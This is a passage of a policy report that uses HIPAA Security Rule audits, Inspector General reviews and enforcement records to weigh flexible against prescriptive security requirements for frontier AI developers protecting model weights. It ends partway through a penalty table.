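# Prescriptive and Flexible Security Requirements for AI Developers: Evidence from Health Data Enforcement

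## How flexible security rules work and what they are expected to do

The HIPAA Security Rule is the main United States federal regulation on the security of electronic health information. It applies to health care providers, health insurers, the clearinghouses that convert and pass on medical claims, and the contractors who handle patient data for any of them. Together, these are called the regulated entities. Congress required the rule in the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in February 2003, and hospitals, doctors and all but the smallest insurers had to comply from April 2005. HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces it.

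Security requirements can be prescriptive or flexible. A prescriptive requirement names the measures an organisation must take, such as encrypting every laptop or demanding a second proof of identity at each remote login. A flexible requirement sets a goal or a process, usually using the word "reasonable", and lets the organisation choose the measures. The Security Rule is mostly flexible. A hospital chain and a dentist with two employees follow the same legal text, and each decides what it has to do by assessing its own situation.

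Officials and researchers now face the same choice between prescriptive and flexible rules for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. A central worry is theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that anyone who copies the weights can run the model and bypass its protections for a fraction of the training cost. Developers have commercial reasons to guard the weights. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND doubt that those reasons are enough to protect against a capable nation state, because companies racing one another may treat security as a burden that slows them down. In health care, flexible rules have covered more than a million organisations,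 and two decades of audits, penalties and breach reports are available to examine.

### Standards, specifications and risk analysis

The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, publishes the text in force in June 2026 as *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*. It opens with general duties, which include ensuring the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all the electronic health information an organisation holds and protecting that information against reasonably anticipated threats. Eighteen standards follow, grouped as administrative, physical and technical safeguards. Each standard briefly states something the organisation must have in place. For instance, the access control standard requires technical policies and procedures that admit only the people and programs with access rights. Every regulated entity must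 meet every standard that applies to it.

Most standards include more detailed instructions called implementation specifications. An organisation must carry out the "required" specifications, but it may replace or omit an "addressable" one if it documents why that measure is not reasonable and appropriate for it. In 2025 HHS proposed abolishing the addressable category, but the 2026 text still has it.

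The safeguards contain 14 required specifications and 22 addressable ones. The required specifications are mostly procedures, such as analysing risks, punishing staff who break security policy, writing a disaster recovery plan and signing contracts with contractors. The only two required technical specifications are a unique identifier for each user and a procedure for reaching records in an emergency. The addressable specifications include encryption of data in storage and in transit, protection from malicious software, log-in monitoring, password management and the procedure for cutting off a departing employee's access. Multi-factor authentication does not appear in the text; the authentication standard requires only procedures to verify that people are who they claim to be.

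In choosing measures, an organisation must take four factors into account:

- its size, complexity and capabilities
- its technical infrastructure, hardware and software security capabilities
- the costs of security measures
- the probability and criticality of potential risks to the health information

The first three items on that list describe the organisation and its budget. Only the last concerns risks to the information, and it does not mention the patients whom a leak would harm.

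The other requirements depend on two required specifications, risk analysis and risk management. Risk analysis is an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the threats and vulnerabilities to all the electronic health information the organisation holds. In risk management, the organisation then puts in place enough security to reduce those risks to a reasonable and appropriate level. An organisation that skips the risk analysis has no basis for its later decisions about addressable specifications. The current text sets no interval for repeating the analysis, but it requires organisations to review their security measures "as needed".

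The regulated entity itself judges its risks and whether its measures are adequate. It must keep the written record for six years, but the rule does not require it to send that record to HHS or anyone else outside the organisation.

### Encrypting stored data at an imaginary clinic

An imaginary clinic has four doctors and nine other staff. Patient records sit on a server in a locked room. The doctors carry laptops with copies of their own patients' files. A check-in terminal, bolted to the front desk, holds one day's appointments and erases them at closing time. The clinic has to deal with the addressable specification on stored data, which reads in full: "Implement a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt electronic protected health information."

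The office manager starts from the risk analysis, which lists the three places where patient data are stored and estimates the danger at each. A doctor will probably lose a laptop within a few years, and each laptop holds several thousand files. A burglar is unlikely to steal the server, though an intruder might reach it over the network. The terminal holds little worth stealing.

The rule then requires the clinic to assess whether encryption is a reasonable and appropriate safeguard in its environment, given how much it would contribute to protecting the information. Encryption is clearly reasonable for the laptops, because disk encryption comes with the operating system and takes an afternoon to switch on. The clinic must therefore implement it there, even though the rule labels encryption "addressable."

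Encrypting the server is harder because the clinic's records program is old, the vendor does not support an encrypted database, and a new system would cost $60,000. The clinic concludes that encryption is not reasonable for now. It must then write down why and adopt an equivalent alternative if one is reasonable. In 2003 HHS described an acceptable alternative as one that "accomplishes the same end" as the measure it replaces. Suppose the clinic installs a better lock and an alarm. The lock accomplishes the same end against burglars but does nothing against an intruder on the network. An office manager and four doctors must decide whether the lock is equivalent, which is a question of security engineering.

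For the terminal, the clinic may decide that it needs neither encryption nor a substitute, provided it still meets the access control standard. It must document this decision too, along with its reasons and how it meets the standard.

The clinic can fail to do the analysis, fail to write anything down, or write down a poor judgement. OCR can prove a missing analysis or a missing document from the file alone. But it has to argue that a judgement was poor, and the clinic can respond by citing its size and budget, which the rule lists as factors.

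### Why HHS chose flexibility

Congress first chose the word "reasonable" in HIPAA, which required organisations to maintain reasonable and appropriate safeguards. The law also required HHS to consider the cost of security measures and the needs of small and rural providers. HHS published a proposed rule in August 1998 and received about 2,350 comments from hospitals, insurers, professional associations, law firms, health workers and private citizens. In the preamble to the final rule, *Health Insurance Reform* (2003), HHS responds to these comments and explains why the rule is flexible.

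HHS made the rules flexible partly because it concluded that the organisations differed too much in size, resources, installed technology and risk for any single set of solutions to suit them all. In its examples, a doctor whose only employee is a spouse may not need formal procedures for ending an employee's access, and a small office might sensibly keep paper copies where a hospital would need electronic checks that nobody has altered the data.

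HHS also chose flexible rules because technology changes quickly. Commenters warned that specific requirements would go out of date and might hold back better products, and HHS agreed, citing the spread of hand-held devices with internet access. It wrote the standards to be "technology-neutral" so that organisations could adopt new tools without waiting for a new regulation. HHS also looked for an existing industry standard to adopt, but found none that was comprehensive, independent of particular technologies and usable by organisations of every size.

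The addressable category was a compromise. The 1998 proposal contained 69 mandatory "implementation features", and many commenters called the list too burdensome. Some wanted the features made optional, and others wanted them removed. Although HHS was defending flexibility, it refused to delete them because it thought standards alone would be too general for organisations to understand and apply, or for the government to enforce consistently. Drawing on advice from federal security experts and a 1997 National Research Council report, HHS kept 13 features mandatory because it judged that no organisation could protect its data without them. Many of the others became addressable.

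HHS loosened other parts of the rule too. It replaced a proposed "internal audit" with a review of system activity, and let each organisation decide how extensive and frequent that review should be. It also removed the word "formal", which had reminded commenters of Defense Department instructions.

Several commenters objected at the time that if each organisation set its own rules, the regulation would create paperwork with no real gain in security. Others complained that HHS was leaving the actual standards to the organisations' discretion, at the expense of patients' privacy. HHS replied that organisations could not make "their own rules, only their own technology choices". That reply understates what the rule allows, because under the addressable procedure an organisation also decides whether to have a given measure at all. Elsewhere in the same preamble, HHS called the means of protecting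 health information "business determinations and decisions to be made by each covered entity".

HHS said that organisations that implemented the rule adequately would leave health information "as protected as is feasible for that entity". It read Congress's word "ensure" as a duty to take steps to the best of the organisation's ability, balancing risk against cost. The 2003 rule therefore called for protection in proportion to what each organisation could manage, and did not guarantee that a patient's data would be equally safe everywhere.

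### Types of requirement, and the separate question of who checks

"Flexible" covers several different things. Mitch and colleagues distinguish four types of security requirement.

A prescriptive requirement specifies a security measure and often how to carry it out. The payment card industry's security standard, for example, sets detailed controls on network access and procedures for testing them. An outcome-based requirement sets a result, such as a developer being able to withstand a given class of attacker, and leaves the means open. Until 2023 the US government regulated high-risk chemical plants this way, through 18 performance standards such as deterring theft. A risk-informed requirement becomes stricter as the threats an organisation faces increase. Hybrid requirements combine these approaches. The chemical programme was a hybrid because it applied only to sites holding more than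 certain quantities of dangerous chemicals.

The Security Rule is also a hybrid. Its required specifications are partly prescriptive, and its four factors make it risk-informed. Mitch and colleagues also call it outcome-oriented, which fits the general duty to "ensure" confidentiality, but only loosely because of how HHS read that word. Nobody can test a clinic against the rule the way they could test it against a requirement such as "a thief who steals a laptop must not be able to read the files on it". The rule mostly prescribes a process of assessing risks, choosing safeguards, documenting those choices and reviewing them.

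Each type has known weaknesses. Prescriptive requirements are easier to understand and enforce, but organisations may assume that complying makes them secure. The requirements can also be wrong for a site. For example, an order to fence the perimeter makes little sense for a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus. According to Schuett and colleagues, US nuclear regulators moved away from detailed prescription from the 1990s onwards, after it had become clear that the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island.

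Flexible requirements fit varied organisations better and leave room for new methods, but organisations can use their discretion to underinvest in security. To guard against that, someone has to review their security plans, which takes skill and money, and reviewers may disagree about how much security is enough.

The Volkswagen diesel scandal, which Schuett and colleagues cite as a stark case of companies gaming specific rules, shows the risk of predictable checks at least as much as the risk of prescriptive rules. The emission limits that Volkswagen evaded set a result and left the engineering to the manufacturer, and the company cheated by having its cars recognise the test.

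Arguments about HIPAA often conflate how a requirement is written with who checks compliance. Mitch and colleagues treat requirements and verification as distinct parts of any regime, which can be combined in different ways. The Defense Department at first accepted its contractors' word that they had implemented a set of cybersecurity controls. It now requires many of them to pass a third-party assessment, but their duties remain prescriptive. In the chemical programme, the requirements were flexible and the government reviewed each plant's security plan. This is a form of independent verification, in which someone other than the regulated organisation checks that the measures exist and work.

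The Security Rule combines flexible requirements with self-assessment. OCR checks compliance only through occasional audits and through investigations after a complaint or a breach. Poor results under HIPAA could therefore come from the flexible wording, the lack of regular outside checks, or both. Evidence that cannot separate these causes is of little use in drafting rules for others.

### What theory predicts

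Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, gave the classic economic account of the difference between rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Kaplow used "standard" to mean any flexible legal command, not one of the Security Rule's eighteen standards. The account distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court or an agency settles the content of a standard afterwards, when a case comes up.

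Timing determines who pays. A rule costs more to write, but lawmakers pay that once. Under a standard, every organisation must work out what an enforcer would accept, and every enforcer must work it out again case by case. Let *C* be the extra cost of drafting the rule, *n* the number of organisations that face the question, *a* the extra cost to each of finding the answer under a standard, *m* the number of cases that enforcers decide, and *e* the extra cost of deciding each one. The rule is cheaper overall when

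*C* < *n* × *a* + *m* × *e*.

HIPAA covers more than one million organisations. If each spends only $200 of staff time deciding whether to encrypt laptops, together they spend more than $200 million on a question that HHS could have answered once. There are few frontier developers, so this part of the argument supports flexibility much more strongly for them than for clinics.

The inequality holds only where the same measures suit nearly every organisation. Where the right measures vary, a single rule imposes useless ones on some organisations and leaves dangers unaddressed at others. Kaplow responded that a law's complexity is separate from when its content is decided, so lawmakers who know enough in advance can write a detailed rule with exceptions for different cases.

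In Kaplow's account, people learn what the law requires when it is inexpensive to do so. When the law is vague, many will not pay for advice and will guess instead, so the threat of a penalty guides their behaviour poorly. Decided cases can fix this over time by turning a standard into something close to a rule, but only if there is a steady supply of them.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer came at the problem from the regulator's side in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They studied food safety, industrial accidents and toxic chemicals, fields in which governments had begun to require firms to analyse their own hazards and plan against them. A regulator, they argued, can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results come out. Intervening at the action means mandating a technology. Intervening at the results means setting a performance target. Intervening at the planning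 stage is management-based regulation. The best choice depends on how alike the firms are and on whether the regulator can measure results:

| | Results are easy to measure | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms are alike** | Mandated technology or performance target | Mandated technology |
| **Firms differ** | Performance target | Management-based regulation |

The Security Rule closely fits the model of management-based regulation because it requires risk analysis and risk management. Health care also meets the theory's conditions for this type of regulation, since organisations differ enormously and a clinic's security is hard to measure. On this theory, HHS chose the right approach in 2003.

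Coglianese and Lazer add, however, that management-based regulation works on the condition that the government can examine both a firm's plan and what the firm did with it. Firms are allowed to plan for themselves because they know more about their own hazards than the government does. But they do not bear all the harm, so a firm may produce a thin plan or never carry out a good one. A regime that collects plans without examining them gives up most of the benefit.

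Schuett and colleagues apply this literature to frontier AI. They reject the choice between "rule-based" and "principle-based" regulation as a false one and place each requirement on a spectrum of specificity. Where a requirement belongs on the spectrum depends on whether regulators understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and whether companies' incentives match the public interest. Where those incentives diverge from the public interest, Schuett and colleagues recommend either more specific requirements or considerable oversight of how companies apply general ones.

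They put security, including the protection of model weights, "somewhere in the middle of the spectrum". Controls are complex and depend on implementation details, and much about AI-specific attacks is uncertain. But experts had already written fairly prescriptive guidance, probably because national security specialists know a great deal about resisting sophisticated attackers.

For frontier AI as a whole, they recommend starting with high-level principles, under close supervision by regulators and third parties, and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. The supervision would be heavy, and might even include regulators permanently stationed in developers' offices. They say a more rule-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions turn out to be contestable. Two of these assumptions are that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that developers can cope with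 regulatory uncertainty. Neither describes a small medical practice, so HIPAA's record cannot by itself refute them. They also assume that the companies' incentives do not match the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and information, which fits health care much better.

### When flexibility should fail

Taken together, these accounts predict failure under five conditions, each of which leaves traces in the record.

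The most basic reason organisations may underinvest in security under flexible rules is that most of the harm falls on others. A clinic pays for encryption, but its patients bear most of the harm from a leak, so a clinic free to balance risk against expense will tend to buy too little. If this explanation is right, we would expect organisations to leave out cheap, well-known measures and add them after a penalty or a breach has imposed costs on them. The explanation applies only partly to frontier AI developers, because the theft of a model also hurts its owner. But if the thief used the model to attack other people, the owner would not bear most of the damage.

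Flexible duties work less well when the regulator has little capacity, because they need more checking than prescriptive ones. An inspector has to judge the organisation's reasons as well as the result. An organisation that expects nobody to read its risk analysis can save money by not writing one. A large gap between what organisations report about themselves and what outsiders find on inspection would be a sign of this problem.

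Flexible rules can also be expected to fail where nobody can observe the results. A clinic with no known breach may be secure, lucky, or unaware of an intruder. Without feedback, organisations cannot learn from their mistakes, and bad risk analyses stay in use as easily as good ones. Signs of this problem would include long delays between an intrusion and its discovery, and a high share of breaches that organisations learned about from outsiders.

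Self-assessment also requires someone able to do it. Mitch and colleagues report that smaller health care providers found the required risk assessments difficult because they lacked in-house expertise and the expectations were complex. If missing expertise is the main problem, large hospital systems with security departments should do clearly better than small practices under the same rules. If the large systems fail in the same ways, something else is the cause, and the comparison is more worrying for AI, because frontier developers do not lack technical staff.

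The last condition concerns wording, because a court can enforce a rule only where the text lets it recognise a violation. The encryption specification requires "a mechanism" but does not set the number of devices it must cover. If courts overturned penalties on appeal, or if the regulator settled cases for small sums because it feared an appeal, that would show that the vague wording protects careless organisations.

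The theories also imply results that would support flexibility. Encryption has become far cheaper since 2003, and cost is one of the factors an organisation must consider. If the rule works as HHS intended, encryption should have spread through the sector as its price fell, with no change to the rule's text. A prescriptive rule written in 2003 might still require clinics to maintain safeguards suited to backup diskettes.

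Several of the five conditions would also weaken a prescriptive requirement. If no one inspects, organisations can ignore a named measure as easily as a vague one. The Security Rule offers a test of this because risk analysis is a required specification, which no organisation may reject as unreasonable. If organisations mostly perform the analysis but then make poor choices based on it, the problem lies in the discretion the rule gives them. If they mostly skip it, they are breaking one of the rule's firmest requirements, and adding more firm requirements would not help much unless someone also checked compliance.

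## What government audits found when they checked self-assessments

Most OCR investigations start with a complaint or a breach, so they show how organisations behaved where something had already gone wrong. Audits can include organisations that nobody has complained about, which makes them a better test of whether ordinary hospitals and clinics carry out the risk analysis they must do themselves under the Security Rule. The HITECH Act of 2009, which promoted electronic health records, also required HHS to audit regulated entities periodically. OCR has published results from two rounds of audits, one in 2012 and one in 2016 and 2017.

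### The pilot audits of 2012

OCR hired the accounting firm KPMG to write an audit protocol and carry out the first round of audits. KPMG tried the protocol on 20 organisations and had completed 115 audits by the end of 2012 (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2013). The auditors worked on site and examined each organisation's practices as well as its documents.

*Audits of HIPAA Covered Entities Find Security Compliance Most Challenging*, ECRI's account of an April 2013 talk by Linda Sanches of OCR, reports that only 11% of the 115 audited organisations complied with the rules. Security accounted for 60% of the problems, privacy for 30% and breach notification for 10%. TeachPrivacy, a privacy training company, broke down the security results by type of organisation. Of the 59 health care providers that KPMG audited on security, 58 had at least one failing. A complete and accurate risk analysis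 was missing at 47 of the providers, 20 of the 35 health plans and 2 of the 7 clearinghouses. In total, 69 of the 101 organisations lacked this document, on which the rest of the Security Rule depends.

Many of the 69 had done some analysis. Leon Rodriguez, then OCR's director, described the typical case in Health Data Management's *What HHS/OCR Will Look for in HIPAA Compliance Audits* as a shallow analysis that the organisation had not updated when it adopted new information systems or changed its business.

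The pilot gives some support to the idea that missing expertise explains the failures, since clearinghouses, whose business is processing data, did best. But the pilot included only seven clearinghouses, and more than half of the health plans failed too.

KPMG also assigned a cause to each of the 980 problems it recorded. Benton Institute's *Audits find organizations unaware of new data, privacy rules* reported that the most common cause, behind nearly a third of the problems, was that the organisation did not know about the requirement. Most of these problems concerned provisions that state explicitly what an organisation must do, so they do not fit Kaplow's prediction that people will not pay to find out what an unclear command means. Ignorance accounted for 39% of the privacy problems and 27% of the security problems, so it was not more common under the more flexible security rule.

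Organisations that passed an audit of an addressable specification had almost always implemented the measure in full, rather than using their freedom to do something else. Either few organisations wanted that option, or few of those that used it could justify their choice in writing.

No audit in the pilot led to a penalty or a settlement.

### The desk audits of 2016 and 2017

The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) covers the second round of audits, in which OCR tried the cheaper method of reviewing documents that organisations sent in, without visiting them.

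OCR sorted health organisations into pools by type, size, location and public or private ownership, then used an algorithm to draw names at random from each pool. It also checked whether the chosen organisations were already under investigation or had conflicts of interest with its audit contractor. The draw produced 166 health organisations, of which 150 were providers, including 83 medical practitioners, 27 pharmacies and 25 hospitals. OCR then asked all 166 to list their contractors and drew 41 at random from the combined list.

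A second random draw assigned 103 of the health organisations to questions on privacy and breach notification, and 63 to questions on risk analysis and risk management. The contractors all faced three questions, on risk analysis, risk management and reporting breaches to their clients.

Each organisation had ten business days to upload its documents. For risk analysis, OCR asked for the current and earlier analyses with their results, the policies behind them, and evidence that the responsible staff could get at the documents and that someone reviewed them from time to time. The auditors compared this material with the protocol, sent the organisation a draft, considered its reply and gave a rating from 1 to 5 on each requirement:

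- 1: the organisation meets the goals and objectives of the requirement
- 2: it substantially meets the criteria
- 3: it has tried, but the implementation is inadequate or shows a misunderstanding
- 4: it has made negligible efforts, for example by submitting policies copied straight from an association's template
- 5: it has given OCR no evidence of a serious attempt

OCR counted only the first two ratings as positive. The table regroups its results for the health organisations.

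| Requirement | Organisations audited | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 or 5 | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post the privacy notice prominently online | 103 | 75 (73%) | 4 | 21 | 3 |
| Notify patients of a breach on time | 103 | 73 (71%) | 2 | 21 | 7 |
| Include the required content in the privacy notice | 103 | 36 (35%) | 40 | 27 | 0 |
| Include the required content in breach letters | 103 | 29 (28%) | 24 | 45 | 5 |
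| Carry out a risk analysis | 63 | 9 (14%) | 20 | 34 | 0 |
| Give patients access to their records | 103 | 11 (11%) | 27 | 65 | 0 |
| Manage the risks found | 63 | 4 (6%) | 15 | 44 | 0 |

None of the 63 health organisations earned a 1 for risk analysis. The contractors did slightly better, with 7 of 41 rated 1 or 2 on risk analysis and 5 of 41 on risk management, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

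The documents that organisations submitted show why their ratings were low. Asked for a risk analysis, some sent a description of a patient's prescription coverage, a paper on pharmacy fraud, or a page on which staff had signed a code of conduct. Others sent policy manuals bought from a third party, with no sign that anyone had adapted or acted on them. Providers commonly submitted records of a security vendor's work without an analysis of why they needed it. Some assumed that a security product they had bought satisfied the whole Security Rule. Outside companies hired to do the analysis also frequently failed to meet the requirements.

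Organisations did worse on risk management partly because it depends on risk analysis. An organisation that has not identified its risks cannot show that its security plan addresses them. But some had identified risks and not acted on them, and a few had listed encryption among their own planned fixes but never implemented it, or took unreasonably long to do so.

More than half of the 63 organisations made negligible or no effort at risk analysis, so they broke a firm duty before reaching the parts of the rule that allow discretion. The 20 organisations rated 3 had tried to produce an "accurate and thorough" analysis but misjudged what that meant.

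A few organisations improved over time. One small provider had an inadequate analysis in 2010, a much better one in 2013 and a comprehensive one in 2015. But another wrote a sound risk management plan in 2013 and never updated it.

### Specific requirements failed too

The table doesn't consistently show that organisations obey specific rules and neglect flexible ones. The top and bottom rows seem to show this pattern, but the rows between them don't fit it.

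By law, a breach letter must say what happened and when, which types of information were involved, what patients should do to protect themselves, what the organisation is doing about the breach, and how to contact it. None of these items requires a risk assessment or a judgement about cost. Still, 67% of the organisations left something out of their letters. Many wrote only that they had investigated and taken appropriate action, which was not enough detail.

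The privacy notice should have been easier still, because HHS publishes model notices that an organisation can fill in with its own details. An organisation that does this has largely complied, whereas one that copies a model risk analysis has not assessed its own computers. Yet only 2 of 103 organisations fully met the notice requirement, and most did not copy the model notice even though they were allowed to.

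Organisations did about as badly on patient access as on risk analysis. The rule gives them 30 days to answer a request, but many told OCR they had 60. Many others said no patient had ever asked for a record. OCR doubted this, since patients routinely ask for laboratory results or a copy of a bill.

The two requirements that organisations mostly met are both specific, and each calls for a single act that anyone can check afterwards. A reader can test whether a link on a home page works, and an auditor can compare the date on a letter with the 60-day limit. Patients can see the contents of breach letters and privacy notices just as easily, but they are unlikely to notice that a paragraph is missing.

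Some of the gap arises because a list is harder to complete than a single act, even if organisations obey each item equally often. If an organisation gets each of the five items in a breach letter right 78% of the time, and the items are independent, it gets all five right about 29% of the time (0.78 to the fifth power). That is almost exactly the share that OCR rated 1 or 2. On that assumption, organisations complied with each item about as often as they met the deadline. The assumption is generous, because an organisation that omits one item is likely to omit others, and because a rating of 2 allowed for small weaknesses. But a low pass rate for a list of fixed measures does not prove that organisations ignored most of the list.

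Long lists of required items do not alone explain the poor results on risk analysis. If they did, most of the failures would be near misses, but 34 of 54 were rated 4 or 5, as were 44 of 59 on risk management. On privacy notices, which do have a long list, 27 of 67 failures were rated that low. Patient access, with 65 of 92, looks more like the risk requirements. It takes a working procedure, with staff who recognise a request and a record of what they did, and a clinic cannot produce that by filling in a form.

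### What the desk audits could not measure

The samples were small. With 63 organisations, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 25% for risk analysis and 3% to 15% for risk management. Both intervals are still far below the one for online posting, about 64% to 80%.

A more important limit is that OCR picked these requirements partly because the 2012 audits and its own investigations had found weaknesses in them, so they do not represent HIPAA as a whole. OCR has also described participation as voluntary, and if careful organisations were more willing to take part, the true rates are lower than the table suggests.

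The auditors judged documents, so they may have underrated organisations that had decent security but poor records. Of the 56 health organisations and contractors that replied to OCR's draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misinterpreted the law or the request for documents. The auditors could also have overrated some organisations, since a hospital with a well-written risk analysis may still have unpatched servers. The 2012 audits partly address this problem, because KPMG's staff visited the organisations and still found that two-thirds lacked a complete risk analysis.

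Scoring may also have favoured precise requirements. Auditors have little room to disagree about whether a deadline was met, but a strict auditor can find something missing in almost any analysis that has to be "thorough". OCR also did not publish ratings by provider size, so the report does not show whether the 25 hospitals did better than the practitioners and pharmacies that made up most of the providers.

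### Paying providers to analyse their risks

From 2011, Medicare and Medicaid paid hospitals and clinicians to adopt certified electronic record systems. To qualify, a provider had to attest that it had conducted or reviewed the security risk analysis that the Security Rule requires. This condition still applied to both hospitals and clinicians at the time of the desk audits.

Organisations that could show some evidence of risk management commonly sent OCR the documents they had kept for the payment programme. OCR judged these documents incomplete because the payment condition covered only information in the certified record system, while the Security Rule covers all the electronic health information an organisation holds. A clinic could meet the payment condition with an analysis that ignored patient files in its email or on an old laptop.

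The payments did get some providers to write assessments, but those assessments covered only what the payment condition required. A developer that had to certify the security of one named system to win a contract would have the same reason to leave out the rest of its network.

### The Inspector General's reviews of OCR

The HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the department's own agencies, has examined OCR's audits several times. In November 2013, its report *The Office for Civil Rights Did Not Meet All Federal Requirements* criticised OCR for not assessing risks, setting priorities or establishing controls for the periodic audits Congress had ordered. OCR generally agreed with the recommendations but replied that it had received no money for a permanent audit programme. The trade news site Healthcare Dive reported that another review, of privacy enforcement, found that OCR mainly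 reacted to complaints and still had not fully set up the audits.

The most detailed review is the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024). OCR's published protocol has 180 elements. The 2016–2017 audits covered eight of them, and no organisation was audited on all eight. Only two of the eight, risk analysis and risk management, came from the Security Rule, and none tested a physical or technical safeguard, such as the controls that keep intruders out of a system. OCR had also planned a smaller number of comprehensive on-site audits but never carried them out.

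The follow-up was more limited than the audits. OCR identified more than 70 organisations with serious compliance problems and opened three compliance reviews, one of which concerned the Security Rule. It did not require the audited organisations to fix the problems the auditors found, and did not check whether they had. It ran no more audits in the rest of the Inspector General's review period, which ended in 2020, and had still started none by June 2024.

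Yet the Inspector General concluded that OCR had met its legal duty to audit. The HITECH Act requires "periodic" audits but sets no number or interval, so OCR could meet this flexible requirement with a minimal programme of 207 audits in two years, followed by a long gap.

In an August 2024 reply, OCR's director, Melanie Fontes Rainer, blamed a lack of funding. From fiscal year 2010 to 2023, annual complaints rose from 11,426 to 46,401, and reports of breaches affecting 500 or more people rose from 2 to 721. The number of investigators fell from 130 in 2010 to a low of 60 in 2022, then rose to 91 in 2023. That year there were about 510 complaints and eight large breaches per investigator, though the complaints include civil rights cases outside HIPAA. Healthcare Dive reported that OCR's budget stayed at around $38 million from 2018 to 2020.

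OCR accepted three of the four recommendations and rejected the one to ensure that organisations correct the failings auditors find. It argued that the law lets an organisation pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a corrective plan, that OCR has no power to seek a court order, and that a duty to correct would discourage organisations from taking part in voluntary audits. The Inspector General replied that an organisation that pays a penalty must still comply with the rule. The Inspector General has the better argument on that point, but OCR's last objection shows a flaw in the design of its audits. OCR had chosen to make them voluntary, so organisations could decline if they expected serious consequences.

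Funding explains much of the shortfall. OCR opens a review after every large breach report, and those reviews take up most of its capacity for investigating organisations on its own initiative. In 2024 it opened 730 compliance reviews, 663 of them in response to large breaches that had already exposed patients' data, according to its *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* for that year.

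OCR oversees too many organisations for a conventional audit programme to be feasible on any likely budget, though the same would probably not be true for a regulator with only a handful of frontier developers to inspect. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *OCR Enforcement Activity* cites OCR's estimate of 822,600 covered entities (providers, health plans and clearinghouses) and one million contractors. The second round of audits reached about one in 8,800 of these organisations, so a careless clinic could reasonably have expected never to be asked for its risk analysis.

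### Audits since 2024 and tests of hospital systems

The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) announced a third round of audits for 2024–2025 on its web page *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program*. It planned to examine 50 organisations on the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware, which would be a better choice of subject than in 2016. OCR promised an industry report once the audits were complete. In May 2026 the page still listed the report as forthcoming and had no results.

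It is unclear when the audits began. On the page, which it last reviewed on 31 December 2024, OCR described them as already started, but it told Congress that it had started no audits in 2024 for lack of money. The trade publication TechTarget reported a reorganisation and layoffs at OCR in 2025.

In July 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General closed its four recommendations. It recorded three as implemented, including the one to extend audits to physical and technical safeguards. It closed the fourth, on ensuring that organisations correct their failings, as unimplemented.

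Meanwhile, the HHS Office of Inspector General had begun to test hospital systems by attacking them, which the desk audits did not do. Its *Audits of the Effectiveness of HHS's Governance To Ensure Hospitals Implement Measures* sets out a plan to assess security at ten hospitals. Three sets of results had appeared by June 2026.

At the first hospital, testers examined 26 systems that anyone could reach over the internet. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's July 2025 report, *A Large Northeastern Hospital Could Improve Certain Security Controls*, two had weaknesses that could let in unauthorised users, and 16 systems and 13 web applications had flaws an attacker could manipulate.

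At the second hospital, testers sent staff fraudulent emails and captured login details from those who fell for them. With those details, the testers were able to enter an account management application because it did not require a second proof of identity (HHS Office of Inspector General, *A Large Southeastern Hospital Could Improve Certain Security Controls*, 2026). The Security Rule does not mention multi-factor authentication, so the hospital broke no named requirement by omitting it. Even flawless documents would not have revealed the gap unless the hospital's own risk analysis had already identified it.

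The third hospital passed. HHS Office of Inspector General's *A Small Southeastern Hospital Had Effective Cybersecurity Controls*, from June 2026, reports that the hospital had built a custom system to block suspicious activity, and that it detected and flagged the simulated attacks. The report makes no recommendations. This hospital was the smallest of the three by the Inspector General's labels, and it operated under the same flexible rule. Three hospitals are far too few to support a claim about size, but this result counts against the view that small organisations cannot protect themselves when free to choose their own measures.

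## What enforcement cases and court rulings show

A hospital that fails one of the Inspector General's test attacks receives recommendations, while fines and settlements come from OCR's investigations. Those cases show how much a violation costs and how courts treat the Security Rule's open wording when an organisation contests a fine.

### From no fines to record settlements

At first, in 2005, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs the main public insurance programmes, enforced the Security Rule, while OCR enforced the separate Privacy Rule. CMS waited for complaints and fined nobody. In October 2008 the HHS Office of Inspector General reported that CMS had not carried out any compliance reviews of its own. The 1996 Act also kept fines low, at no more than $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement.

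HHS's *Resolution Agreements*, a running list of settlements and fines, begins in July 2008, more than three years after most organisations had to comply. The first entry is Providence Health & Services, a hospital group that paid $100,000 after losing tapes, disks and laptops that held the unencrypted records of about 386,000 patients.

The HITECH Act of February 2009 raised the penalties, required organisations to report breaches and allowed state attorneys general to sue. That July, HHS moved enforcement of the Security Rule to OCR. The list has only seven entries up to the end of 2011. Only one of them is a fine, the $4.3 million that Cignet Health in Maryland was fined for refusing to give patients their records. In March 2012 an insurer, BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee, paid $1.5 million after thieves took 57 unencrypted hard drives. This was the first settlement to result from the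 new breach reports. Annual payments peaked in 2018 at about $28.7 million, of which the insurer Anthem paid $16 million.

### What a violation can cost

The HITECH Act ties the penalty to how much the organisation was at fault. The table gives the 2026 amounts. Each cap applies to one organisation's violations of one requirement in one calendar year.

| Level of fault | Penalty per violation | Yearly cap in the regulations | Yearly cap OCR applies |
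|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not reasonably have known | $145 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,461 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $100,000 |
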